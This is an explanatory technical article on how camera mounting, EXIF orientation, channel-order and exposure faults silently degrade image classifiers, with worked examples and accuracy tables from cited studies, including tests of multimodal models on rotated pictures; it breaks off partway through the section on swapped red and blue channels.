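# Camera Installation and Exposure Faults in Image Classifiers: Flipped, Rotated, Colour-Swapped and Badly Exposed Inputs

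## What does an image classifier take for granted about its input, and when is a failure silent?

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, with a score. Shops use classifiers to recognise products, and clinics use them to screen photographs of the eye for disease. Most classifiers in research on camera faults are convolutional networks, which are neural networks that slide small learned filters over the image and combine their responses layer by layer. Developers train such a network on labelled photographs, often more than a million. They adjust its internal numbers (the weights) until its labels mostly agree with the human ones, then keep the weights fixed.

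The training photographs share properties that nobody writes down. People took them the right way up, software stored their colours in one particular order, and few of them are nearly black or nearly white. A trained network can be relied on only for new pictures that share these properties. An acquisition fault is an error in camera mounting, exposure or image conversion that gives the classifier a valid array of numbers with the wrong content. For example, an installer may hang a camera upside down, a line of code may swap red and blue, or a shutter may stay open too long. The program keeps running as before, but its labels may become less accurate.

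### From the scene to the array

When a camera above a shop counter photographs a red cup, light from the cup passes through the lens and falls on the sensor, a grid of light-sensitive cells. Shutter time and aperture set the exposure, which is how much light the cells record, and the sensor gain (the ISO setting) then scales the signal. Values beyond the recordable range become pure black or pure white, and this loss of detail is called clipping. The camera's electronics produce an array of height × width × 3, with three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for every pixel, one each for red, green and blue. For an ordinary high-definition picture, that is 1080 × 1920 × 3, or about 6.2 million numbers.

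The pixel array does not record which edge of the picture was the top of the scene or which of each pixel's three values is red. Both are conventions, and the program that reads the array has to follow the same conventions as the program that wrote it.

*ML-EXRAY* (Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues, 2021), a paper on debugging networks that run on phones and other small devices, describes the rest of the path for an Android app. The app extracts the red, green and blue channels from the camera's raw bytes, resizes the picture to the network's input size (often 224 × 224 pixels) and converts the values to the required number format. It then runs the network and reports the class with the highest score. The conversion includes normalisation, a fixed rescaling of the pixel values. Both the rescaling and the channel order vary between networks. Among the ready-made classifiers in the software library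 Keras, MobileNet needs channels in red, green, blue (RGB) order with values scaled to between −1 and 1, VGG needs blue, green, red (BGR) order, and DenseNet needs values between 0 and 1.

### Filters, ReLU and softmax

The first operation in the network is the filter. A simple one covers a 2 × 2 block of pixels in a grey picture, with weights of +1 for the two upper pixels and −1 for the two lower ones. (A typical first-layer filter is larger, for instance 3 × 3 pixels across all three colours, which makes 27 weights.) At each position, the network multiplies each pixel value by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias, here −0.7. Where bright sky (0.8) meets dark ground (0.2) below it, the result is 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.7 = 0.5. A step called ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged, so 0.5 goes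 on to the next layer.

If the picture is upside down, the same filter at the same edge gives 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.8 − 0.8 − 0.7 = −1.9, which ReLU turns into zero. Halving the brightness of the upright picture gives 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.1, which also becomes zero. A filter for red things, with +1 on the first channel and −1 on the third, likewise gives zero for a red object when the red and blue channels are swapped. Other filters, which gave zero before, start to respond. The later layers then receive combinations of responses that seldom or never occurred in training.

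A convolutional network slides each filter across the picture, so an edge gets the same response wherever it lies. The network therefore copes fairly well with a cup that stands a little further to the left. But each filter has a fixed top and bottom and a fixed first and third channel, so sliding it does not help when the picture is upside down or those channels are swapped.

After the last layer the network has one number per class, and softmax turns these class scores into values that look like probabilities. For scores $s_1, \dots, s_K$ it computes

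$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{e^{s_1} + \dots + e^{s_K}}$$

With three classes (cup, lamp, chair) and scores of 3, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 23.80. Dividing each by that sum gives 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The network returns "cup", with the largest value, 0.844, as its confidence score.

The formula divides by the total, so the three values sum to 1 whatever the scores are. Nearly equal scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 give 0.367, 0.332 and 0.301, and the label is still "cup". Scores of −7, −9 and −10 give exactly the same output as 3, 1 and 0, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A picture that resembles none of the classes can therefore still be labelled "cup" at 84%, provided it resembles the other classes even less. The classifier has no output for "none of these" unless its developers trained one as a separate class.

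*KS(conf)* (Sun and Lampert, 2018), which proposes a statistical test on confidence scores, gives examples from VGG19, a 2014 network with about 144 million weights, trained on the 1,000 object categories of ImageNet. The network correctly labels a photograph of a ski as "ski", but labels the same photograph "shovel" when it is rotated by 180°, as it would be if the camera were upside down. It labels a completely black image "web site" and a pattern of random noise "tennis ball".

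The authors chose these individual pictures to make a point, so the pictures can't show how often a turned image gets a wrong label. The result for the black image does generalise, because a trained classifier normally computes a fixed function and so gives every perfectly black frame the same label and score. If a lens cap left on made every frame perfectly black, this classifier would label them all "web site". Newer networks that end in an ordinary softmax would very likely label these pictures differently, but they would still have to assign a label to each one.

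### Loud and silent failures

Some faults stop the program. If a camera delivers a grey picture with one channel to a classifier whose first layer expects three, the multiplication is impossible and the software raises an error. This loud failure is helpful because somebody has to fix the fault before the classifier can run. Software researchers also distinguish loud from silent errors in programs generally. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) separates crash bugs, which end in an exception, an endless hang or a memory error, from silent bugs, which have no immediate or obvious symptom.

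An image classifier fails silently when it loses accuracy without an error message, crash or other visible sign. Acquisition faults tend to be silent because the software checks the shape of the array but not its content. The table shows what happens to a 1080 × 1920 picture before it reaches a network that takes 224 × 224 × 3 input.

| Fault | Array from the camera | Array after resizing | Error |
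|---|---|---|---|
| One grey channel | 1080 × 1920 × 1 | 224 × 224 × 1 | yes |
| Turned by 90° | 1920 × 1080 × 3 | 224 × 224 × 3 | none |
| Turned by 180°, or mirrored | 1080 × 1920 × 3 | 224 × 224 × 3 | none |
| Red and blue exchanged | 1080 × 1920 × 3 | 224 × 224 × 3 | none |
| Far too dark or too bright | 1080 × 1920 × 3 | 224 × 224 × 3 | none |

The quarter turn in the second row is the exception because it exchanges height and width, giving the camera's array the wrong shape. A program that compared this shape with the expected one would catch the fault immediately. But resizing squeezes upright and rotated images into the same square, so the network receives an array of the correct shape with the scene on its side.

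Normalisation errors can also be silent. If a model was trained on pixel values from −1 to 1 and the code supplies 0 to 1, it receives black as middle grey and the whole picture looks washed out. Qiu and colleagues point out that recognition will still seem to work, but much less accurately. Such faults can appear without any change to the classifier. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026), which covers industrial devices, lists a colour-space mismatch, a changed exposure policy and a hidden resize among the things that can alter the network's input while the application code stays the same.

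Sun and Lampert (2019), in the journal version of *KS(conf)*, formally define a classifier as operating "outside of its specifications" if the probability distribution of its inputs in use differs from the distribution in training. The causes they name include problems with the image acquisition set-up, and they note that a system with perfect accuracy under its intended conditions can fall to chance level or below once it leaves them. The definition covers more than silent failure. If a supermarket's customers suddenly buy only cheap products, the distribution changes, but the classifier may still label those products correctly. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) observe in *Failing Loudly* that distributions shift all the time and that many of the shifts do no harm. An alarm for every change would therefore fit the definition but raise many unnecessary alerts.

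### Why operators may not notice

The people who run a classifier do not know how accurate it is in use. Measuring its accuracy would require comparing its labels with the true ones, and the classifier is there so that nobody has to produce true labels. Rabanser and colleagues add that machine learning software rarely checks incoming data for signs of a shift.

Casual inspection is a poor way to detect these faults, because accuracy usually falls only partway. If a classifier's accuracy drops from 75% to 60% after a fault, someone who looks through 20 pictures should expect five errors before the fault and eight after it, a difference that could easily be chance. The errors also look like the ones the system made before the fault.

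Different teams often train a network and deploy it on a device, and Qiu and colleagues describe how choices about input format get lost in the handover. The deployment team has to rewrite the image preprocessing from scratch, with no easy way to check that it matches what was done in training. Based on conversations with engineers who ship such products, Qiu and colleagues list wrong channel extraction, mismatched resizing, wrong numerical range and wrong orientation as common errors that are hard to detect. They also report that tracking down a deployment problem can take weeks or even months. The camera installer is even further removed from the training process. Sun and Lampert say that most users run ready-made networks as black boxes.

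Data problems can take years to surface. Sambasivan et al. (2021), in *Data Cascades in High-Stakes AI*, interviewed 53 practitioners in India, the United States and Africa about problems that begin in the data and grow as they pass through a system. Problems that began in the physical world took the longest to surface, up to two or three years, and almost always surfaced after the system was in use.

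### How often do these faults occur?

No study seems to have measured how many deployed classifiers run on flipped, colour-swapped or badly exposed pictures. There is proof that these faults happen, and some counts of related things.

Even factory-mounted cameras can produce upside-down images. The supplier Magna recalled rear-view cameras in certain Ford and Chrysler vehicles because they may show a blank or inverted image, according to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2025). The recall covers up to 250,292 units that might have the defect. A service record from the carmaker Stellantis (2025) describes a forward-facing camera that shows its image upside down. A driver looking at the rear-view screen will probably notice the fault, but nobody is watching when the image goes only to a classifier.

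In interviews by Sambasivan et al., 54.7% of practitioners reported problems that started in the physical world, a category that includes camera movement, dust on lenses, changing landscapes and changing human behaviour. Two who worked on road safety in India said that even a slight camera movement led to failures in detecting traffic violations. *From Manual Observation to Automated Monitoring* (2026), a study of dairy calves on working farms, found that detection varied substantially with the camera's mounting angle. Neither source isolates the effect of a flip or a quarter turn.

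*An Empirical Study on Deployment Faults of Deep Learning Based Mobile Applications* (2021) gives the closest thing to a count of software faults. It examined 304 real faults from Stack Overflow and GitHub, and 20.1% of them caused no error or crash. In 39 cases the app ran without an error but returned unexpected results. Developers fixed 19 of those, about 6% of all the faults, by correcting how the app prepared the input or read the output, and only some of the 19 can have been acquisition faults. *torchtest2* (2026), which presents a tool for checking networks before training, reports a similar pattern in a smaller sample. Of 28 cases reproduced from PyTorch programs, 13 raised an exception, nine were silent bugs and six were questions rather than bugs. The tool could not catch six of the nine silent bugs, mostly because they were in the code around the network.

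These figures probably understate the share of faults that are silent, because people don't post questions about faults they haven't noticed. The 2021 study also found few faults in data preparation, partly because developers tend to describe those as ordinary programming problems. Field reports have the same bias towards faults that people notice. *Ego-OSCAR* (2026), on a wearable camera system, reports that 96% of 1,462 recording sessions gave usable data and that overheating, memory-card errors and strained cables caused most of the failures. All three interrupt a recording, whereas swapped colours can go unnoticed because the file is still complete.

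Only loose proxies exist for how often exposure faults occur. In *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras*, 4,057 of 19,408 eye-screening photographs (20.9%) were too poor to grade, counting all causes. *Reproduction study using public data* cites an estimate that about 75% of a large public collection of such photographs is gradable, and lists over- and under-exposure among the defects, along with poor focus and artefacts. Exposure alone must account for less than the ungradable quarter, but photographs can also be somewhat too dark and still pass a human grader. The accounting firm EisnerAmper (2013) recalls finding nine of 20 sampled Philadelphia surveillance cameras fully functioning in 2012, but does not show how many had exposure faults. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) catalogues the ways a vehicle camera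 can fail and simulates the effects, but does not measure how often the failures occur.

Brain imaging is the one neighbouring field where researchers have looked for flips. In *Beware (Surprisingly Common) Left-Right Flips in Your MRI Data*, Glen, Taylor and colleagues (2020) compared pairs of scans of the same person, aligning them once as stored and once with one scan mirrored. They found systematic left-right flips in all three large public repositories they examined, even though experienced researchers had already curated the data. The maintainers confirmed and corrected the flips. The usual cause was wrong or missing orientation information in the file header. Because the two halves of a brain look so alike, a flip is hard to see even when looking for it. The paper gives no overall rate of flips.

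## What happens when the camera is mirrored, upside down or turned on its side?

Most wrongly oriented pictures result from how the camera is mounted. A camera built to stand on a shelf gives an upside-down picture when an installer hangs it from the ceiling, and a camera screwed to a door frame may give a sideways one. Many cameras have menu settings to correct this, often a "flip" option that swaps top and bottom and a separate "mirror" option that swaps left and right. A camera that hangs upside down needs both. If the installer switches on only "flip", the picture looks upright but is mirrored, and people may not notice unless there is writing in view. A factory reset can clear the settings and bring back the original fault.

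A phone's sensor is fixed in place, so a photograph taken with the phone upright is often stored sideways. The phone leaves the pixels as they are and records the orientation as a number from 1 to 8 in the file's metadata, in the EXIF orientation tag. Any program that opens the file then has to rotate the picture itself. Browsers can do this automatically, according to Huawei Cloud's *Adaptive Orientation*, a manual page for an image-processing service. A developer who checks the photographs in a browser may therefore see them all upright, while the classifier receives them sideways.

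The eight values cover the four possible turns, each with and without mirroring. The corrections in the table follow the order on a browser test page from the CSSWG, the group that develops the web's style-sheet standard.

| Tag | Correction the program should make | Picture if the program ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | upright |
| 2 | horizontal flip | mirrored |
| 3 | 180° turn | upside down |
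| 4 | vertical flip | upside down and mirrored |
| 5 | 90° anticlockwise, then vertical flip | on its side and mirrored |
| 6 | 90° clockwise | on its side, turned anticlockwise |
| 7 | 90° clockwise, then vertical flip | on its side and mirrored |
| 8 | 90° anticlockwise | on its side, turned clockwise |

Turning a phone can only produce EXIF orientation values 1, 3, 6 or 8, because rotating a camera doesn't mirror its picture. The other four values describe mirrored pictures, which require a mirror or a software setting.

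Image libraries differ in whether they apply the orientation tag by default. According to its documentation, PyTorch's *decode_image*, a function that loads pictures for neural networks, can apply the tag only for JPEG and PNG files, and the option is off by default. (PyTorch has deprecated the function since version 0.29 of its torchvision library and directs developers to a newer package, TorchCodec, so anyone who migrates should check the orientation again.) The image decoder from the chip maker NVIDIA rotates the picture by default. So does OpenCV, a widely used vision library, judging by its loading flags on Docs.rs, which include one that disables rotation. A team that trains with NVIDIA's decoder and deploys with PyTorch's, leaving both at their defaults, will feed its classifier sideways phone photographs that were not in its training data.

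A software update can have the same effect. The bug report *cv2.imread changes behaviour between 62 and 64 release* (tomaszgrygiel, 2022) describes a PNG photograph that OpenCV's Python package loaded correctly in version 4.5.5.62, as 844 × 1500 pixels. With the same line of code, version 4.5.5.64 ignored the orientation tag and loaded the file as 1500 × 844. This is one user's report about one file. A program that then resized every image to 224 × 224 would have raised no error.

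### The same pixels in a different order

Flips and quarter turns move pixels around without changing their values. Take a picture with $h$ rows and $w$ columns, counted from zero, and write $I(r,c)$ for the pixel in row $r$ and column $c$. The new picture $I'$ is then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{horizontal flip:}\quad & I'(r,c)=I(r,\;w-1-c)\\
\text{vertical flip:}\quad & I'(r,c)=I(h-1-r,\;c)\\
\text{180° turn:}\quad & I'(r,c)=I(h-1-r,\;w-1-c)\\
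\text{90° clockwise:}\quad & I'(r,c)=I(h-1-c,\;r)
\end{aligned}
$$

A tiny picture with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) becomes (2, 1), (4, 3) after a horizontal flip and (3, 4), (1, 2) after a vertical one. A 180° turn gives (4, 3), (2, 1), the same result as doing both flips. A quarter turn clockwise gives (3, 1), (4, 2).

All four pictures contain the numbers 1 to 4 once each, so a program that knows which fault occurred can undo it exactly. For the same reason, average brightness and average colour don't change and can't be used to detect the fault.

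### Why a convolutional network reacts

A 3 × 3 version of the earlier filter for bright sky above dark ground has the rows (1, 1, 1), (0, 0, 0) and (−1, −1, −1). With sky at 200 and ground at 50, it gives 3 × 200 − 3 × 50 = 450. On the upside-down picture it gives 150 − 600 = −450, which ReLU again turns into 0. Turning the picture on its side also gives 0, because the top and bottom rows then cover the same mix of sky and ground and cancel.

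Mirroring leaves this filter's response at 450, but only because each of its rows is symmetric from left to right. The same filter turned on its side responds to edges that are bright on the left and dark on the right, and it gives −450 when such an edge is mirrored. Convolution by itself therefore protects the network no better against mirroring than against an upside-down camera.

There is a general rule behind this. Write $k(i,j)$ for the filter's weights, with $i$ and $j$ running from −1 to 1, and $Vx$ for the vertically flipped version of a picture $x$. The response of the filter to the flipped picture at row $r$, column $c$ is

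$$\sum_{i,j} k(i,j)\,x(h-1-r-i,\;c+j)\;=\;\sum_{i,j} k(-i,j)\,x(h-1-r+i,\;c+j)$$

The right-hand side is the response of an upside-down filter to the original picture, at the mirrored position. The same holds in every later layer, apart from small effects where a layer skips positions. Giving a network an upside-down picture is therefore equivalent to giving the upright picture to a network with all its filters upside down. The answer is guaranteed to stay the same only if every filter has an upside-down counterpart that the later layers use in the same way. Training on upright photographs does little to produce such counterparts, because skies are nearly always above the ground and wheels below the car.

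Vision transformers, the other common type of image classifier, have no built-in protection either. They cut the picture into small squares, often 16 × 16 pixels, convert each square into a list of numbers using the same learned weights, and add a learned code for the square's position. A vertical flip turns each square over and moves it to a different position.

### How much accuracy the fault costs

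The most useful measurements come from *Performance degradation of ImageNet trained models by simple image transformations* (Maheshwari, 2022), which tested four ready-made classifiers on the 50,000 validation pictures of ImageNet. ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 are convolutional networks with 50 and 152 layers, and ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16 are medium and large vision transformers. The table gives the percentage of pictures for which each classifier's top label was correct.

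| Network | Normal | Horizontal flip | Vertical flip | 90° clockwise | 10° clockwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 75.9 | 51.6 | 49.7 | 74.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 54.1 | 53.4 | 77.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 76.6 | 76.5 | 46.9 | 46.5 | 74.4 |
| ViT-L/16 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 | 76.8 |

A vertical flip or a quarter turn lowers every network's accuracy by 24 to 30 percentage points, roughly a third of its original accuracy. Size hardly helps, since ResNet-152 loses almost as much as ResNet-50 despite having three times as many layers. Qiu and colleagues found a wider range of losses for a quarter turn, 21 to 39 points, in networks designed for phones.

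Even so, the classifiers assign the right label out of 1,000 about half the time. The right class is among ResNet-50's five highest scores for 76% of vertically flipped pictures, compared with 93% of unflipped ones. An operator checking the output would see many sensible labels.

The transformers lose more than the convolutional networks, but architecture may not be the reason, because the pairs probably also differ in their training. Srivastava and Grill-Spector (2018) tried to separate the two influences in *The Effect of Learning Strategy versus Inherent Architecture Properties*. They trained seven convolutional networks to identify 101 people from photographs of their faces, all upright and the same size, and then tested them on turned, shifted, resized or blurred faces. Earlier training on a large and varied collection of pictures improved a network's tolerance of these changes more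 than the choice of architecture did. They did not test transformers, so the gap in Maheshwari's table remains unexplained.

The damage also varies widely between classes, which averages over 1,000 classes don't show. In *Studying Invariances of Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Bunne, Rahmann and Wolf (2018) gradually rotated pictures of single classes and recorded the softmax outputs of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and of a ResNet. For an orange, the output stayed constant at every angle. For objects that look the same upside down, it fell and then recovered at 180°. For most other things, it fell sharply. A fruit classifier could therefore lose little accuracy if its camera were upside down, while one that recognises chairs or cups might do far worse than the averages suggest.

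### Why mirroring usually does no harm, and where it does

The first two columns of the table are nearly identical. ResNet-50 loses 0.2 points, which is small enough to be chance, and ViT-L/16 gains 0.01. Convolution does not provide this tolerance, so it must come from the pictures.

Classifiers tolerate mirrored pictures partly because cars and dogs face left about as often as right, and partly because developers usually train for it. During training, a program mirrors each picture with a probability of one half and keeps the label, so the network learns to give both versions the same answer. Training on altered copies like this is called augmentation. Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020) point out in *Visual Chirality* that many ImageNet classifiers are trained with horizontal flips. Few developers add vertical flips, since upside-down photographs are rare in normal use.

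Lin and colleagues point out that mirror augmentation relies on a picture $x$ and its mirror image $Hx$ being equally likely, or $D(x)=D(Hx)$, where $D$ is the probability distribution of the pictures. To measure how far real photographs depart from this, they trained a ResNet-50 to tell originals from mirrored copies. If the two were exactly equally likely, no network could do better than 50%. On Instagram photographs of people, theirs reached 92%. Some of that accuracy came from faint traces that JPEG compression leaves near the picture's edges. When the researchers used random crops, which weakens those traces, accuracy fell to 80%. It fell to 74% after they also removed photographs with writing in them.

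The remaining clues included shirt buttons, wristwatches (mostly on the left arm) and the way people hold phones. On a more general Flickr collection, where many pictures show no people, the network's accuracy was only 55% to 59%. Photographs in general are therefore close to symmetric, though photographs of people are much less so.

Mirroring does not matter for most classifiers, because a watch on the wrong wrist is still a watch. It does harm when the correct label depends on left and right, as when a classifier must distinguish "turn left" signs from "turn right" signs. If its developers trained it without flips and it is nearly perfect, a mirrored camera makes it nearly always wrong on these two classes, which is far worse than guessing. If they trained it with flips but left the labels unchanged, each arrow appeared equally often under both labels, so the classifier can only guess,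 even when the camera is not mirrored.

Mirrored writing causes similar trouble. A shop's classifier may tell two brands of coffee apart by the lettering on the packet, and mirrored letters are rare in training sets. Flip augmentation helps because the mirrored word still belongs to the same brand, but the network then has to learn both forms.

In medical images, left and right are often part of the finding. The heart normally lies towards the patient's left, so a mirrored X-ray of a healthy chest resembles dextrocardia, a rare condition in which the heart lies on the right. In a photograph of the retina, the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye) is on the side nearer the nose, so a mirrored right eye looks like a left eye. Mirroring may not change the result from a classifier that grades disease, but a classifier that identifies which eye is shown will be wrong. Glen and colleagues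 found mirrored brain scans in public collections, which shows that experts can miss such files, although their study did not involve a classifier.

### From the vertical flip to the upside-down camera

A camera that hangs upside down turns its picture by 180°, and Maheshwari tested vertical flips but no 180° turns. The missing figure can be estimated, because the 180° turn is a vertical flip followed by a horizontal one. Write $H$ for the horizontal flip, $V$ for the vertical flip and $f(x)$ for the label that the network gives to picture $x$. If the network is indifferent to mirroring, so that $f(Hx)=f(x)$ for every picture, then

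$$f(\text{180° turn of }x)=f(HVx)=f(Vx)$$

and the upside-down picture gets the same label as the vertically flipped one.

The weak point is the assumption that the network ignores mirroring in "every picture". The equation relies on this for upside-down photographs, but the network learned it on upright ones, and the table confirms it only for those.

A second argument avoids the problem by instead assuming that mirrored scenes are as common in photographs as their originals and have the same labels. A large collection of photographs is then statistically the same as its mirrored version, so any network must have the same average accuracy on both collections after a vertical flip. Vertically flipping a mirrored photograph gives the original turned by 180°, so average accuracy must be the same for vertically flipped photographs as for those turned by 180°. The Flickr result of Lin and colleagues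 suggests that the assumption is roughly right for general photographs.

Maheshwari's quarter-turn results provide a check on whether mirroring matters. An anticlockwise quarter turn is the same as mirroring the picture, turning it clockwise and mirroring it again. If photographs are roughly symmetric and mirroring doesn't affect the network's accuracy, even on pictures that lie on their side, both turns should give about the same score. ResNet-50 scores 49.7% clockwise and 50.1% anticlockwise, ViT-B/16 scores 46.5% and 46.8%, and the other two networks differ by even less. About 52% for ResNet-50 and 47% for ViT-B/16 are therefore good estimates for an upside-down camera, at least on photographs like those in ImageNet.

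### Slight tilts and black corners

Cameras that hang a few degrees crooked are probably more common than cameras that hang upside down. Rotating a stored picture by 10° does more than rearrange its pixels. The new pixel positions fall between the old ones, so the software has to interpolate. The rotation also moves the corners of the scene out of the frame and leaves empty corners that the software must fill. A real tilted camera has no empty corners because the scene continues beyond the frame.

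Maheshwari does not state the fill, but used the software library imgaug, whose default is to fill new pixels with black and keep the frame at its old size. For a square picture turned by an angle $\theta$ of up to 90°, the share of black is

$$1-\frac{2}{1+\sin\theta+\cos\theta}$$

This lets readers compare the black area with the loss of accuracy. The black shares are upper limits, because they would be smaller if the program rotated the pictures before cropping them.

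| Angle | Black share of the picture (%) | Loss, ResNet-50 (points) | Loss, ViT-B/16 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 4.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 10° | 7.3 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 25° | 14.1 | 6.7 | 7.5 |
| 45° | 17.2 | 15.3 | 16.7 |
| 90° | 0 | 26.4 | 30.0 |

The largest loss occurs at 90°, where the rotated picture has none, so black corners cannot explain the damage from quarter turns. They might explain a good part of the loss at small angles. When Maheshwari blanked out a rectangle covering 9% of each picture, ResNet-50 lost 3.3 points, twice its loss at 10°. Missing picture area alone can therefore cause a loss this large, although corners usually contain less of the object than a rectangle elsewhere would.

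Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested a ResNet-50 on turned and shifted ImageNet pictures in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. It scored 76.0% on normal pictures, 67.9% after random turns of up to 30° in either direction, and 63.4% after random turns and shifts combined. They then trained a network on pictures placed on a larger black canvas, so that nothing could leave the frame. It scored 73.6% on unmoved pictures and only 46.6% after random turns and shifts, so lost content was not the main cause of the drop in accuracy.

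However, their experiment does not rule out an effect from the black fill itself. In another test, they filled the gaps with a reflection of the picture, and networks trained with one kind of fill did significantly worse on the other. The figures for 5° and 10° are therefore best read as upper estimates of the effect of a slightly crooked camera.

Even when rotation lowers average accuracy only slightly, it can often change the network's answer for individual pictures. Engstrom and colleagues tried 31 angles between −30° and 30° on each picture and counted it as correct only if the network was right at all of them. Accuracy fell to 45.0%. The angles that led to errors were scattered, so the network could classify a picture correctly at one angle, wrongly at a slightly larger one and correctly again beyond that.

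More recent networks have the same weakness. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) simulated a change in camera aim that moves the picture by one pixel. They tested DINOv2, a large transformer trained without labels, by using its internal description of a picture to find the most similar one among 1,300 others of the same class. For 38% of the test pictures, some one-pixel shift led to a different match, while the label changed for under 7%. Shifman and Weiss did not test flips or turns, but their result makes it unlikely that a huge training set automatically makes a network insensitive to the camera's position.

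### Tests of multimodal models from 2025 and 2026

Multimodal language models take a picture and a question and reply in words, so people can use them as classifiers without training a model themselves. In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) asked such models how far a picture had been turned, with four possible answers. They kept 350 photographs after leaving out those whose orientation is hard to tell, such as a simple table top seen from above. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 50 of these photographs, which human judges were also tested on. Angles are anticlockwise, and guessing would give 25%.

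| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 41 | 81 | 59 |
| o3 | 100 | 45 | 70 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 50 | 72 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 87 | 65 | 85 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95 | 57 | 3 | 15 |

With only 50 photographs, differences of a few points mean little, but the overall pattern is clear. The 2025 models nearly always recognised an upright picture. The larger ones usually recognised an upside-down picture too, but all of them had trouble telling the two quarter turns apart. In a separate test with only two possible answers, GPT-4o called about 85% of all quarter turns anticlockwise, whichever way the picture had been turned. The high scores for upright pictures are less impressive because a model that answers "upright" whenever it is unsure will get them right. Qwen, the smallest model in the table, got 95% of the upright pictures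 right and 3% of the upside-down ones.

Additional information, such as captions and depth maps, did not reliably help. Niu and colleagues then trained Qwen on 1,000 other photographs. Its accuracy on upside-down pictures rose to about 80%, but whenever it improved on quarter turns in one direction, it got worse on those in the other.

A voting method worked better for GPT-4o. The program turns the picture by a further 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, asks the model how far each version is turned, subtracts the added turn from each answer and takes the majority. This takes four queries per picture. One version is always upright and another upside down, and GPT-4o recognises both orientations well. Its accuracy rose from 65% to 88% at 90° and from 21% to 86% at 270°, but fell slightly on upright pictures (to 86%) and upside-down ones (to 80%). For Qwen, the method evened out accuracy across the orientations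 at 52% to 56%, a large drop on upright pictures.

A model may recognise what is in a picture even if it cannot name the picture's orientation. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, found that many models can read or recognise an upside-down picture. The same models failed when given the upright picture and asked to predict how it would look after a 180° turn. Their predictions for pictures of text were almost never right and tended to revert to the original wording.

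There is also evidence that turning a picture changes what a model reports about its content. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026), a thesis, graded whether Google's Gemma-3 described the same people and scene when a picture was turned. The descriptions were unstable until the model received extra training on turned pictures. These grades are qualitative, and RotBench scores the orientation instead of the object, so neither gives a loss in labelling accuracy to compare with the 24 to 30 points in Maheshwari's table.

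## What happens when the red and blue channels are swapped?

Most programs store a pixel's colours in RGB order, but some use BGR. If a picture moves between the two without conversion, red and blue are swapped, so a tomato turns blue and a clear sky turns orange. Objects keep their positions and outlines, so this fault is milder for most classifiers than an upside-down camera, though it can be much worse for a classifier that relies on colour.

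### Where the two orders come from

OpenCV returns pictures in BGR order by default. Dakkak, Li and colleagues (2020) attribute this to legacy reasons in *MLMODELSCOPE*, a paper on a platform for testing models under controlled conditions. They add that Caffe and Caffe2, two early neural network frameworks, adopted the same order, whereas TensorFlow and PyTorch use RGB. A developer who loads pictures with OpenCV therefore has to swap the channels, usually with one line of code, before passing the pictures to a PyTorch network. If that line is missing, the pictures still look normal when OpenCV displays them, because its display function also expects BGR.

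A trained network works properly only with the channel order it learned in training. The architecture does not determine that order. Before training, the filter weights are random numbers and no channel has a special role, so the network can learn either order equally well. *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing* (2018) confirmed this by training networks on pictures with reordered channels, which hardly changed their error on test pictures.

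Developers therefore have to look up the order for each set of weights. In Keras, VGG needs BGR and MobileNet needs RGB, so an app that works well with one will lose accuracy if somebody swaps in the other without changing the rest of the code. Published accounts can conflict. Qiu and colleagues say Inception expects BGR, but Dakkak and colleagues specify RGB for Inception-v3. Both may be right if they used different weights. Both accounts also date from 2021 or earlier, so the documentation that comes with the weights is a safer guide.

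### What the swap does to pixels and filters

Swapping the red and blue channels turns a red pixel with the values (200, 60, 40) into (40, 60, 200), a strong blue, and turns yellow into cyan. Pixels with equal amounts of red and blue, such as a grey (128, 128, 128) or a pure green, do not change. On a colour wheel with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°, the swap moves every hue $h$ to $240° - h$.

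A filter that computes red minus blue gives 200 − 40 = 160 for the red pixel. After the swap it gives 40 − 200 = −160, which ReLU turns into 0. The output of a filter that computes blue minus red rises from 0 to 160, so the later layers receive evidence of a blue object.

For the general case, let a filter multiply the red, green and blue values $R$, $G$ and $B$ by the weights $w_R$, $w_G$ and $w_B$. The swap changes its response, before ReLU, by

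$$(w_R B + w_G G + w_B R) - (w_R R + w_G G + w_B B) = -(w_R - w_B)(R - B)$$

In the example, the change is −2 × 160 = −320, which takes the response from 160 to −160. For a larger filter, the change is the sum of the same expression over all the pixels it covers. The response at a pixel changes only if the filter weights red and blue differently and the pixel contains different amounts of them.

This is why the network can still detect shapes after the swap. A filter that finds edges by brightness alone can give all three colours the same weight, so $w_R - w_B$ is zero and its response stays the same, whatever the colours in the picture. The later layers still receive the outline of a cup or the bars of a fence intact. The responses of filters that compare red with blue do change, and the later layers lose the evidence those filters provided. Dakkak, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Frustrated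 with Replicating Claims of a Shared Model?*, therefore expected mistakes mainly on objects that people recognise by their colour, such as lemons.

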